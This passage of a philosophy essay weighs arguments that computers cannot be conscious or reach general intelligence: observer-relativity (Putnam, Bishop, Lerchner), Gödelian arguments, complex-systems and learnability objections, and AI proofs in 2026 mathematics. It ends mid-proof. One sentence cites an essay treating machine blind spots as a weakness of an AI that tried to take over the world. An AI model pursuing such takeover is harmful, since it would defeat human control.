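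On this view, it is a historical fact that a laptop is a computer. Preston compares this to currency. Whether a note is money depends on what a central bank did, so the question has a right answer, even though two countries could issue identical notes, one worth a dollar and the other five pounds. Scientists who describe brains or cells as computing are therefore extending the word to cases where nobody made an assignment. Preston does not object to that, but he denies that they have discovered in nature the same activity that goes on in laptops.

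Functionalists can accept nearly all of this. They need the brain and the machine to share a pattern of cause and effect, whether or not the word "computer" strictly applies to both. The two readings of the first gate share such a pattern, since the output depends on the inputs in the same way under each. To seriously challenge functionalism, a critic has to show that the pattern itself depends on the observer.

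### Putnam's rock and Bishop's pixies

The philosopher Hilary Putnam tried to show this in *Representation and Reality* (1988), where he turned against the computational functionalism he had done more than anyone to establish in the 1960s. In an appendix, he argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton without inputs. A finite automaton is a device with a limited number of states and a rule that fixes which state comes next. Without inputs, it runs through a set sequence.

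The proof starts with a rock lying in the open for four minutes and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B.

1. The rock's surroundings keep changing it slightly, so it never returns to exactly the same total physical state. Call the ranges of states that it passes through in the four minutes r1, r2, r3 and r4.
2. Define A, for the rock, as "r1 or r3", and define B as "r2 or r4".
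3. The rock is then in A for the first minute, B for the second, A for the third and B for the fourth.
4. The laws of physics, given the surroundings, bring about each of these states from the one before. So the rock goes through the automaton's states in the right order, and each leads to the next.

The choice of A, B, A, B is arbitrary. Someone who wanted the rock to implement a longer or more complicated sequence would only need to divide the time into shorter intervals and group them differently.

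The result is weaker for automata that have inputs and outputs, because a rock doesn't answer questions. For these automata, Putnam concluded that anything with the right outward behaviour also counts as having any inner organisation a functionalist might specify. But functionalists introduced inner organisation because they thought outward behaviour wasn't enough. If Putnam was right, functionalism "would imply behaviourism", as Bishop and Nasuto quote him.

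Bishop turned this result into a *reductio ad absurdum* called "Dancing with Pixies", the argument about consciousness that he combines with the Chinese room. Suppose that a robot is conscious because it runs a certain program. Over any one minute the robot receives a particular series of inputs. Given those inputs, the program goes through a single sequence of states, as an automaton without inputs does. By Putnam's proof, a rock goes through that sequence too. So the rock has the robot's experiences and every other experience that a program could produce, and by the same reasoning so do clouds, rivers and the economy. Bishop finds this absurd and rejects the idea that running a program makes anything conscious.

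The reasoning is valid, but one could instead reject another premise, Putnam's very generous idea of what it takes to implement a program. Chalmers rejected it in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996). A machine implements a program only if it would also have followed the program in circumstances that never arose. Putnam's definitions cover only what the rock actually did. If someone had kicked the rock in the second minute, it would have entered some state outside r1 to r4, and the definitions don't assign that state to A or B.

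Chalmers saw that requiring the mapping to hold in other circumstances wasn't quite enough, because one can construct such a mapping for a rock that contains a reliable clock and a dial that someone can set to different starting positions. He concluded that automata whose states have no parts are a poor model of minds. He proposed instead a model in which each overall state consists of many smaller ones, much as a computer's memory consists of many cells. Each smaller state must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the program requires.

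This condition is very demanding. A memory of only a hundred two-valued cells has 2<sup>100</sup> possible states, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, and the system must be built so that each would lead to the right next state. Ordinary computers meet the condition because engineers designed them to. There is no reason to think that a rock has a hundred parts that happen to depend on one another in this way. So Chalmers's reply seems to defeat the claim that everything implements every program, and with it the conclusion about pixies. It doesn't show that each system implements only one program. The gate with three voltage levels, for example, implements more than one.

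### Kripke and the function a machine computes

Even if everyone agrees on the labels, what a machine computes is still open to doubt. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that people mean addition by "plus", given that they have only ever added a limited set of numbers. Plough's *Computers Can't Do Math* (2024), an essay for general readers, applies the argument to machines and explains it with a story about two children. One of them, Saul, does well in a test of single-digit sums. When they want to buy two gumballs at 40 cents each, he says that they need 67 cents. He also says that 50 plus 50 is 67. Evidently he had always been doing something other than addition that gives the same answers for small numbers.

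A pocket calculator can hold numbers only up to a certain length, so everything it ever does fits both addition and infinitely many other functions that agree with addition up to that length and then differ. Appealing to what it would do with more memory and no wear doesn't settle which function it computes, because real machines overheat and break, and what a machine would do includes its faults. To set the faults aside, one must already know which function it is supposed to compute, and Kripke thought that this depends on what the designer intended. The essay quotes the philosopher James Ross, who followed Kripke and wrote that a machine adds "the way puppets walk".

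Kripke's argument was originally about people, so it is awkward to use against machines alone. People too have done only a limited number of sums, make mistakes, and will die before reaching most numbers. Plough answers that if people were in the same position as machines, mathematics would be "basically fake", and that it is easier to believe people have a grasp of number which nobody can yet explain. That may be a good reason to think people really add, but until someone can say what this grasp is, it is hard to be confident that no machine could have it.

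The essay also predicts that blind spots will affect the performance of every AI on a digital computer. For example, a computer that stores every number in a common 32-bit format can't represent 16,777,217, although it can represent the whole numbers on either side. The essay compares this to a fault in GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, which often treated the name "SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute". It discusses such blind spots as a possible weakness in an AI that tried to take over the world.

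Finite machines have limits, but so do brains, and programmers can easily store whole numbers of any length that fits in memory. Kripke's argument doesn't support the prediction anyway, because it concerns functions that agree on everything the machine ever does, so it can't imply that the machine will get anything wrong. GPT-6 Astra's score on FrontierMath is the same whichever of these functions its circuits compute.

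### Lerchner's abstraction fallacy

*The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), by Google DeepMind researcher Alexander Lerchner, brought the observer-relativity argument to many new readers in March 2026. PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) reported 28,304 downloads within six weeks and noted that Lerchner's paper doesn't represent DeepMind's views.

Lerchner starts from the standard account of implementation. On this account, a physical system that moves from state *p* to state *p′* implements a program that moves from *A* to *A′* if some mapping *f* takes *p* to *A* and *p′* to *A′*. For the gate, *f* is the rule that 5 volts means 1. Lerchner argues that *A* is a concept, which a living creature forms by picking out what its experiences have in common, and that *f* is an association in that creature's mind. He calls the creature a "mapmaker" because he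 thinks "observer" sounds too passive.

Lerchner's argument depends on distinguishing a digital circuit's physics from the symbols people assign to it. The circuit settles into stable voltages, which is ordinary physics. Someone then assigns a whole range of voltages to one symbol from a fixed list, which Lerchner calls alphabetization. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical event, but it isn't part of the computation if both voltages count as the same symbol. He infers that the computation follows rules set by whoever assigned the symbols, and that these rules are not part of the machine's physics.

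Functionalists think that physics gives rise to computation, and that the right computation gives rise to consciousness. Lerchner argues instead that physics gives rise to consciousness, that conscious creatures then form concepts, and that only then can they assign symbols to those concepts and compute. If so, computation can't explain consciousness, because it requires a conscious "mapmaker" to assign the symbols. The abstraction fallacy is the mistake of treating the mapmaker's description as a process in the machine that could produce a mind.

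Lerchner adds that the meaning of a symbol never affects how a computer operates. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and it would switch in the same way if the symbol meant nothing. That is true, but a neuron also fires because a voltage crosses a threshold. To treat the two differently, he has to assume that experience is part of the physical make-up of a living brain and not of a chip. He may be right, but the point about thresholds doesn't establish it.

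Lerchner's starting point is also open to doubt. *Computation Enables Action*, a reply to him on the forum LessWrong, quotes Alex Bogdan's objection that Lerchner treats having a concept as if it already required consciousness, which risks settling the question by definition. Lerchner considers programs that sort data into clusters without help, but says that a cluster of red things isn't the concept of red unless an experience of red anchors it. A functionalist would deny this, so Lerchner's charge that functionalism is circular holds only for someone who already accepts his account of concepts.

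Lerchner then turns to robots. He agrees that cameras and arms can link a machine's symbols to things in the world. But he thinks it is a mistake, which he calls the transduction fallacy, to expect this to produce experience. He follows a signal through the robot:

1. Sensors turn light or heat into a continuous voltage, and a converter that engineers have calibrated turns the voltage into numbers.
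2. A program works on the numbers and produces other numbers.
3. Motors turn those numbers back into physical force.

The program operates only at the middle stage, on numbers that depend on the engineers' choices. Lerchner compares the robot to a weather model, which doesn't become weather when it receives live data from the atmosphere. He thinks the same is true of robots that learn to go directly from camera images to movements, because their chips still work with numbers in a fixed format.

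Bishop and Nasuto say that older work anticipated all of Lerchner's central ideas. Alfred Korzybski warned in 1933 that the map is not the territory. Searle answered the robot reply by arguing that a camera only supplies more symbols, which is very close to Lerchner's idea of the transduction fallacy. The gate that computes AND or OR comes from a 2013 paper by Matthew Spencer and co-authors including Nasuto and Bishop. Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores made a related point in 1986 with programs that used the contents of memory as screen coordinates and unexpectedly produced regular patterns. One could describe such a program as drawing a circle, though nobody had put the idea of a circle into it.

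Bishop had a similar example, in which the same program plays chess in one setting and controls a strip of coloured lights in an art gallery in another. The claim of precedent is fair for the main conclusions, but Bishop and Nasuto credit Lerchner with the figure of the mapmaker, which makes explicit that somebody has to choose how to divide the physical states.

### Mechanisms without a mapmaker

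The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has the best-known account of computation that does without an interpreter. As described in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026), his account defines a computer as a mechanism whose function is to process certain states according to rules that don't depend on what the states are made of. The names "0" and "1" are arbitrary, but two voltages belong to the same digit if the mechanism responds to both in the same way, and whether it does is a fact about the mechanism. If the gate with three voltage levels feeds a part that reacts the same way to medium and low, then medium and low are one digit in that machine.

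Lerchner objects that this hides the mapmaker without removing it. He imagines a device that steps through a series of stable voltages. The series could stand for a melody, the same melody backwards or a stream of share prices, and nothing in the device determines which.

Ma and Kanai reply that the melody example concerns only labels. They agree that labels are arbitrary and that any theory that made consciousness depend on them would be hopeless. But describing a machine also involves other choices, such as where the system ends, which variables describe it and how finely to divide its states, and these choices can be wrong. Calling 5 volts "0" doesn't change what a person expects the gate to do, but treating two voltages as the same state when the gate responds to them differently leads to false predictions.

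They conclude that if consciousness is a matter of computation, it must depend on features that stay the same when someone renames the machine's states without changing how they affect one another. These features must also show up in what the machine would do if someone intervened on its parts. The AND/OR example doesn't count against such features, because swapping the labels is a renaming of this kind, so a mind could depend only on what the AND and OR readings have in common.

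*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) gives a small worked example. A circuit has an input and two registers, *x* and *y*, all of which can be 0 or 1. At each step, *x* takes the old value of *y*, and *y* becomes 1 if the old *x* and the input differ, and 0 if they are the same. Only *x* is visible from outside. If both registers start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, then *x* goes 0, 0, 1, 0. If an experimenter resets *y* to 0 after the first step, then with the same inputs *x* goes 0, 0, 0, 0.

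A player that just repeats the recording 0, 0, 1, 0 has no part that corresponds to *y*, so nobody could carry out this experiment on it. Unlike the recording, a giant table that lists the right output for every possible series of inputs would also be right for inputs that never came. But it too has no part that plays the role of *y*, unless someone built one in. Putnam's rock has no such part either. An observer can call some state of the rock *y*, but changing that state won't have the effects that changing *y* has in the circuit.

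Kanai and Ma conclude that if consciousness depends on this kind of organisation, anything with the same organisation, including a simulation on a computer, has the same consciousness. They don't claim to have shown that consciousness is computational, but someone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious must say what the simulation leaves out.

They admit that their conditions can allow several ways of dividing up the same system, some finer than others, and that they have no agreed rule for choosing between these. For the gate with three levels, the division that yields AND and the division that yields OR both predict its behaviour correctly, though not completely, and so does a description that keeps all three levels apart. No observer created these patterns, but if consciousness depended on just one of them, something would have to determine which.

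The other difficulty is about events that never happen. The philosopher Tim Maudlin described a machine, Olympia, whose equipment for handling other inputs stands idle during the actual run. It seems strange that disconnecting this idle equipment could end an experience. Kanai and Ma answer that only working parts count, and that their circuit uses the register *y* at every step. That deals with Maudlin's idle machinery, but an ordinary program also contains instructions for cases that don't arise, and those instructions determine how it would respond if they did. If idle parts don't count, such a program differs less from a recording of one of its runs than the theory requires.

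### Bishop and Nasuto's answer

Bishop and Nasuto accept that a machine's causes and effects are real regardless of who is looking. They quote Kanai's slogan: "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." But they argue that "the right organisation" is a type that many different systems could share, and that because types are abstract, someone still has to decide which systems belong to it.

If causal organisation depended on observers because it is a type, storms would depend on observers too. Bishop and Nasuto say that a storm is a storm because it is the right physical process, with the right pressure gradients and movements of moist air. No two storms contain the same air, so "storm" is also a type that many different systems share. People had to invent the word and decide what it covers, but storms can happen without people. If the same is true of causal organisation, being a type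 doesn't make it depend on observers.

Bishop and Nasuto have a better point against followers of Piccinini who think that evolution settles what the brain computes. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski argued that natural selection gives a mechanism its function without any engineer or interpreter. Bishop and Nasuto reply that selection favours mechanisms that help an animal survive, and that several computational descriptions can fit the same useful mechanism. They are right, and this is the same problem as the three-level gate. It suggests that more than one description may be true, which is different from none being true.

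Their other reply is that consciousness depends on more than causal organisation. A living thing continually makes and repairs its own parts, so it has something at stake in what happens to it. They think consciousness depends on this, a view they call metabolic physicalism. A computer could copy the pattern of causes in a brain without having a metabolism. They don't think adding living tissue is enough, either. Nasuto and colleagues built a robot controlled by rat neurons growing on a grid of electrodes, and it showed no sign of understanding or of acting for itself.

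This is a hypothesis about which physical processes consciousness requires, and it no longer relies on observer-relativity. Kanai and Ma agree that a simulation without metabolism would fail if metabolism turned out to be essential, but they ask why it would be. Bishop and Nasuto cite a mathematical result by Robert Rosen and Aloisius Louie that no gradual accumulation of mechanical parts can produce itself as living things do. Even if that result holds for real organisms, it is about life, and one would still need a separate argument that only living things, or things organised like them, can be conscious.

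### What the machine does under any description

Searle allowed that the rapid changes of state in a computer's circuits don't depend on observers. Those changes move a robot's arm, print a design or open a valve no matter how anyone interprets the voltages. Such effects are enough for Chalmers's argument for superintelligence, which defines intelligence by a system's physical outputs. His case for emulating the brain also requires only that the emulation behave approximately as the brain does.

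Although people have to read a machine's output before it means anything to them, an intelligence explosion could do without readers at some stages. If one machine sends the design of a better chip to an automated factory, the factory's equipment responds to the voltages that arrive, and nobody has to decide what they stand for. On Preston's account, the new chip might not strictly be a computer if no person ever assigned 0s and 1s to its states, but it would still outperform the old one.

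Lerchner makes the same distinction. He expects highly capable AGI, but calls it a "non-sentient tool" and says people would owe it no moral consideration. *The Abstraction Fallacy* is therefore an argument about how to treat such machines, and gives no reason to doubt that they will be built. *Computation Enables Action* objects that robots and language models plainly change the world by processing symbols. Lerchner can agree that they change the world, since he attributes the changes to the hardware. If Lerchner's argument works, it undermines Kurzweil's promise that people will live on as software, because a program would have no experiences of its own.

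Bishop and Nasuto argue at the end of their paper that if consciousness affects what people do, then no system "whose behaviour is exhausted by computation" can have all the powers of a conscious person, so computation alone will never produce AGI. They define AGI as a full replication of human intelligence in every area of life, a stricter standard than matching people at most intellectual tasks. They also accept that the output of today's language models is often indistinguishable from that of competent people.

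The inference has two gaps. First, they mention three theories of how consciousness might act on the brain, but say it remains open whether any is correct. Second, even if one is correct, a machine might get the same results by other means, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. Their own view of computation makes the conclusion even harder to reach. If computation is only a description that people apply to physical processes, it doesn't fully account for any real machine's behaviour, because a computer's capabilities depend on its physics, however people describe it.

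## Arguments that the mind is beyond what computers can compute

Unlike Searle and Lerchner, who put no limit on what machines can do, some critics argue on mathematical grounds that computers can never perform as well as people. The oldest such argument starts from Gödel's theorem about formal systems. Newer ones start from the theory of complex systems or from the time that learning takes. All of them threaten Chalmers's first premise, that human-level AI will exist before long, so if any of them is sound, it counts against the singularity itself. Because they imply limits on performance, they can also be compared with what AI did in mathematics in 2026.

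### Gödel's theorem and the argument of Lucas and Penrose

A formal system is a fixed list of axioms with fixed rules for deriving theorems from them. A computer can check any proof in such a system and could, in principle, list all its theorems one by one. The system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and that sentence's negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem: for any consistent formal system that can do elementary arithmetic, there is a sentence of arithmetic that the system can neither prove nor disprove. He built such a sentence, G, for a system F roughly as follows:

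1. Give every sentence and every proof in F its own code number.
2. "*x* is the code of a proof of the sentence with code *y*" is then a relation between numbers. F can express it in arithmetic, just as it can express "*x* is divisible by *y*".
3. Use this relation to write a sentence G that is true exactly when no number is the code of a proof of G.
4. Suppose F proves G. Then some number is the code of that proof. F can confirm this by calculation, so F also proves the negation of G and is inconsistent.
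5. So if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G. But G is true exactly when F doesn't prove it, so G is true.

(To show that F can't disprove G either, Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. J. B. Rosser got rid of it in 1936 by using a more complicated sentence.)

J. R. Lucas used Gödel's incompleteness theorem in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) to argue that no machine can do everything a human mind can. A machine that does mathematics, he argued, can produce only the theorems of some formal system F. If F is consistent, the machine can never produce its Gödel sentence, G, but a mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. Lucas held that the same argument applies to every machine. Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematical insight isn't computable,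 and that the brain must therefore use physical processes that no computer can simulate.

An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms, but the enlarged system would have its own Gödel sentence, and Lucas thought a mathematician could always see that the next one was true. Turing had considered this objection in 1950. He granted that a person might outdo any one machine on such a question, but said that no one could outdo all machines at once and that there might always be a cleverer machine.

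### What the mathematician would have to know

Gödel's reasoning proves only that if F is consistent, then G is true. Putnam pointed out in 1960 that the machine can prove that too. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, F can't prove its own consistency. So the mathematician is ahead of the machine only if the mathematician knows that F is consistent.

Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe that a simple formal system is consistent. But Lucas and Penrose need the same assurance about a system that captures everything a human mathematician could ever prove. Such a system, if it exists, may be as complicated as a brain, and nobody could tell by inspection whether it contains a contradiction. Experts have been wrong about far shorter systems. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years on a system meant to provide a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him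 showing that its axioms led to a contradiction.

Lucas answered that people can't be inconsistent machines. Anything follows from a contradiction, he argued, yet people don't believe everything, and they give up contradictions when they notice them. But engineers could build a machine that drops an axiom when it leads to a contradiction, and failing to notice a contradiction doesn't prove there isn't one.

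In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley illustrated the problem with Lucas's argument using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but that doesn't show that everyone else has a more powerful mind than Lucas. It's therefore unclear why a machine's inability to prove its own Gödel sentence should show that people have more powerful minds than machines.

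In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose tried to avoid the need to inspect F. Suppose a mathematician is certain that her methods never lead to error, and she assumes for the sake of argument that she is F. She can infer that F with this assumption added also never leads to error, and therefore that the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system is true. The enlarged system can't prove that sentence, yet she has derived it from the same assumption. Penrose concluded that she isn't F.

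Chalmers, who reviewed the book in 1995, blamed a different assumption, that mathematicians can be certain their methods never go wrong. That certainty leads to a contradiction whether or not the mathematician is a machine. Take the sentence "My methods will never establish this sentence". If her methods did establish it, it would be false and they would have gone wrong. Since she is certain they never go wrong, she concludes that they will never establish it. But that conclusion is the sentence itself, so her methods have established it. To avoid the contradiction, she has to give up her certainty, which Penrose's argument depends on.

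Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion. In a 1951 lecture he argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human mind can solve. Lucas's conclusion requires ruling out the second possibility. Gödel was inclined to rule it out, but he didn't think he had proved it false. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf reached a similarly modest conclusion, that perhaps people are machines but can never work out which machines they are.

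The argument also concerns a machine that asserts only what it can prove from fixed axioms. Mathematicians guess, make mistakes and correct them, and a program can do the same. In a 1947 lecture, Turing observed that theorems like Gödel's set no limit on the intelligence of a machine that does not claim to be infallible.

### Machine mathematics in 2026

Even if Lucas were right, his argument would show only that each machine cannot prove certain sentences. It could still prove nearly everything mathematicians care about. Penrose's wider view, that mathematicians make discoveries through an insight no computer has, gives more reason to expect computers to fail on hard open problems, but computers solved many such problems during 2026.

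In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number can grow only slightly faster than *n*. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof.

By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is that if a polynomial map passes a certain test for being reversible near every point, another polynomial map reverses it everywhere. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is very quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. Exhaustive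 search is therefore not a plausible explanation of this success.

The pace then increased. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September and released 706 significant results at once in October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points govern how the prime numbers are distributed.

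Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, its library of mathematics, certified that the statement and the proof were correct, as Mint reported in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used several independent checkers.

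Few people expected this so soon. According to Understanding AI, Tao had said in March that mathematicians prized the problem partly because they were fairly sure it needed a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. He had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

Gödel's theorem never ruled out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an AI's help. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof lies inside a fixed formal system. A program that listed the theorems of that system would eventually reach this one, although not in any useful time. Penrose could therefore accept the result without contradicting himself. But even if human insight goes beyond computation, Claude's part of the work didn't require it. The mathematicians who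 trust the proof also lack the kind of advantage Lucas described, because they believe that Lean's logic is consistent, but by Gödel's second theorem no proof within that logic could establish it.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes an announcement in which Alpöge describes combining two quite different ideas from a simplified "toy" problem and steering the work towards the right counterpart for the real problem. Claude then "began to leave me in awe", with steps that he hadn't foreseen. Because both contributed, the proof is consistent with Bishop's claim that a person working with an AI will always be more powerful than that AI alone, but it counts against the idea that the insight has to come from the person.

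One can still ask whether Claude understood what it was doing. In International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that people don't yet fully understand the proof either. Besides certainty, mathematicians want concepts that explain why a statement is true, and Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* describes them as undecided about whether AI can do this "theory building". In OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, researchers found many familiar ideas that nobody had combined before. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating's first impression was that the Riemann proof uses "completely different ingredients". If the Riemann proof turns out to contain no new theory, it will show that existing mathematics could prove more than people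 thought, and that a machine discovered this first.

### The brain as a complex system

Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith take a different route to the conclusion that machines can't equal people. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, accept that everything in the brain obeys the known laws of physics, so they have no need of Penrose's new physics. They argue instead that nobody can turn those laws into a model of the brain that would run on a computer. Put in order, their argument is:

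1. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
2. It is impossible to build a mathematical model that predicts the behaviour of a complex system well enough.
3. Emulating a system in software requires such a model.
4. So nobody can emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
5. The only way to engineer an AGI is to emulate them.
6. So AGI is impossible.
7. The singularity would require a machine that can engineer a more intelligent one. At least early on, this machine would need human help and would have to persuade people to give it, which only an AGI could do.
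8. So the singularity is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith claim that an adequate model of the brain is mathematically impossible, just as it is impossible to write a program that decides for every program whether it will ever stop. This is a stronger claim than technical impossibility, which means that present technology can't do something, and it is distinct from physical impossibility, which means that doing it would break the laws of physics. Faster computers with more memory wouldn't help. Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, and they deny that anyone could engineer even the general intelligence of a crow. If they are right, Chalmers's emulation argument fails, because he assumes that a computer can simulate the physics of a brain as closely as one likes.

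Landgrebe and Smith list several features that make complex systems, such as the weather, the economy and turbulent water, hard to predict. One is non-ergodicity. A system is non-ergodic if averaging over many cases, or over time, loses information about how it behaves. Suppose gamblers' money grows by 50% whenever a coin lands heads and shrinks by 40% whenever it lands tails. Averaged over all possible outcomes, their money grows by 5% a round, so a stake of $100 becomes about $13,000 after 100 rounds. But a gambler who gets 50 heads and 50 tails, the most likely result, ends up with about 50 cents. The average is high because a few gamblers win enormous amounts, so it is a poor guide to what will happen to any one gambler.

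A system is non-Markovian if its next step depends on more than the last one or two steps. Snakes and ladders is Markovian because the next position depends only on the current square and the throw of the die. Dealing cards from a pack without replacing them is non-Markovian, since the chance that the next card is an ace depends on every card dealt so far.

Simple arithmetic nevertheless describes both examples exactly, as long as one follows the individual gambler and keeps a record of the cards. So neither feature by itself puts a system beyond mathematics. Language models, too, generate each word based on thousands of earlier ones, so they aren't limited to the last step or two.

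Novelty is a more serious difficulty. A statistical model learns from samples, but people keep doing new things, so Landgrebe and Smith think it can only sample from a "constantly changing, evasive distribution" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, 2023). The anonymous reviewer also uses the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* to show how hard brains are to model. The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists had mapped all the connections between them but still couldn't model its behaviour. This is good evidence that brain emulation is difficult, though the reviewer was not convinced that it is impossible.

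The second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025), keeps the core argument and adds a chapter on the status of physics. It appeared more than two years after ChatGPT, and they still maintain that machines, including language models, will not master human language.

### Rapaport's replies

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, answered the first edition in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He points out that step 2 conflates the claim that nobody now knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems with the claim that no such method can exist. The conclusion requires the second claim, but the evidence supports only the first. Landgrebe and Smith repeatedly write of "existing" mathematics and "known" types of model.

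Landgrebe and Smith use the halting problem to explain what they mean by mathematical impossibility. No program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If one could, a programmer could use it to build a second program that checks whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite. The first program would then be wrong about the second, so it can't exist. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof about complex systems.

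Landgrebe and Smith expect mathematicians to discover new types of model, but they argue that an adequate model of the brain would take a discovery greater than the calculus, and that physicists as eminent as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and points out that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined the calculus either. He also quotes the textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith rely on, whose authors reject the idea that such systems are incomprehensible and describe them as "algorithmic".

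Rapaport adds that Landgrebe and Smith almost define a complex system as one that nobody can model predictively. By that definition, step 2 is automatically true, but step 1 needs a proof that the brain is such a system. The philosopher Robert Hanna praised the second edition as "formally airtight", and the steps do follow from one another, but that doesn't prove that the brain is a complex system in this sense.

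Rapaport also rejects step 5. A machine can get the same results as a brain without getting them in the same way, and most AI researchers want only the results. Landgrebe and Smith consider other routes to AGI but reject them. Rapaport thinks it is an open question whether intelligence requires anything like a brain, and that AI research is meant to answer it. He compares their argument to saying that the only way to the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

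Landgrebe and Smith object to the idea of copying a brain on the grounds that any approximate model of a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality". This is true of a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. A tiny error in the starting position soon makes a computer's forecast of its position useless, but the simulated pendulum still swings as double pendulums do. Similarly, an emulated brain that soon stopped matching its original might still think as well as the original did. Rapaport makes the related point that people differ widely in intelligence, and an AGI only has to fall within the human range, not match one particular person.

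All models leave things out, and Rapaport argues that thinking depends on these omissions, because a mind that attended to everything would be unable to act. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability that only a mathematical proof can give. Rapaport replies that human drivers don't have it either, and that the cars should be judged by whether they have fewer serious accidents than human drivers do. This seems to be his most damaging reply, because it applies even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that a perfect model is impossible.

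Step 7 is also doubtful. Technology companies already pay thousands of people to build better AI without a machine having to persuade them. And Chalmers's version of the argument that starts from programming ability doesn't require a machine with every human skill.

The results in mathematics don't refute Landgrebe and Smith outright. They called the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, a stunning achievement, but thought its methods worked only in confined settings with completely fixed rules. Lean has fixed rules too, so they could argue that the Riemann proof also belongs to a confined setting. Understanding AI suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. But number theory is much less confined than a board game, and the breadth of the ideas in the proof surprised mathematicians. If number theory still counts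 as confined, the limit Landgrebe and Smith describe would allow machines to do much of the work that an intelligence explosion requires.

In 2023 Rapaport thought that when language models seemed to show insight, they were only finding things already in their data. That may be true of the quasi-Riemann proof, which combines familiar ideas in a new way, but much of human mathematics also combines familiar ideas.

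### A proof about learning from human behaviour

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept for the sake of argument that human thought is computation, so a program that thinks like a person is possible in principle. But they argue that no one can find such a program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*<sup>2</sup>. When *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*<sup>2</sup> steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps needs about 10<sup>30</sup>, too many to carry out in practice.

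The paper imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who collects examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of up to *n* binary digits, with something that a person might do in it. For each situation, some set *B<sub>s</sub>* of the possible behaviours *B* is human-like. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than a fixed limit *K*, that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

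The left side is the probability that the program's behaviour in a random situation is human-like. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing this by chance, and *ε*(*n*) is a small margin. If there are eight possible behaviours and two are human-like, chance gives 25%, and 26% might be good enough. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as its probability of success meets the same kind of minimum.

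The other assumptions are just as generous. The data contain no errors or bias, Ingenia may use any learning method that anyone ever invents, and a suitable program definitely exists. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is intractable. Their proof works by contradiction:

1. Take a source of paired data, *x* and *y*, where *y* is always 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The problem is to decide which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.
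2. Suppose that some learning method *M* solves AI-by-Learning in a reasonable time.
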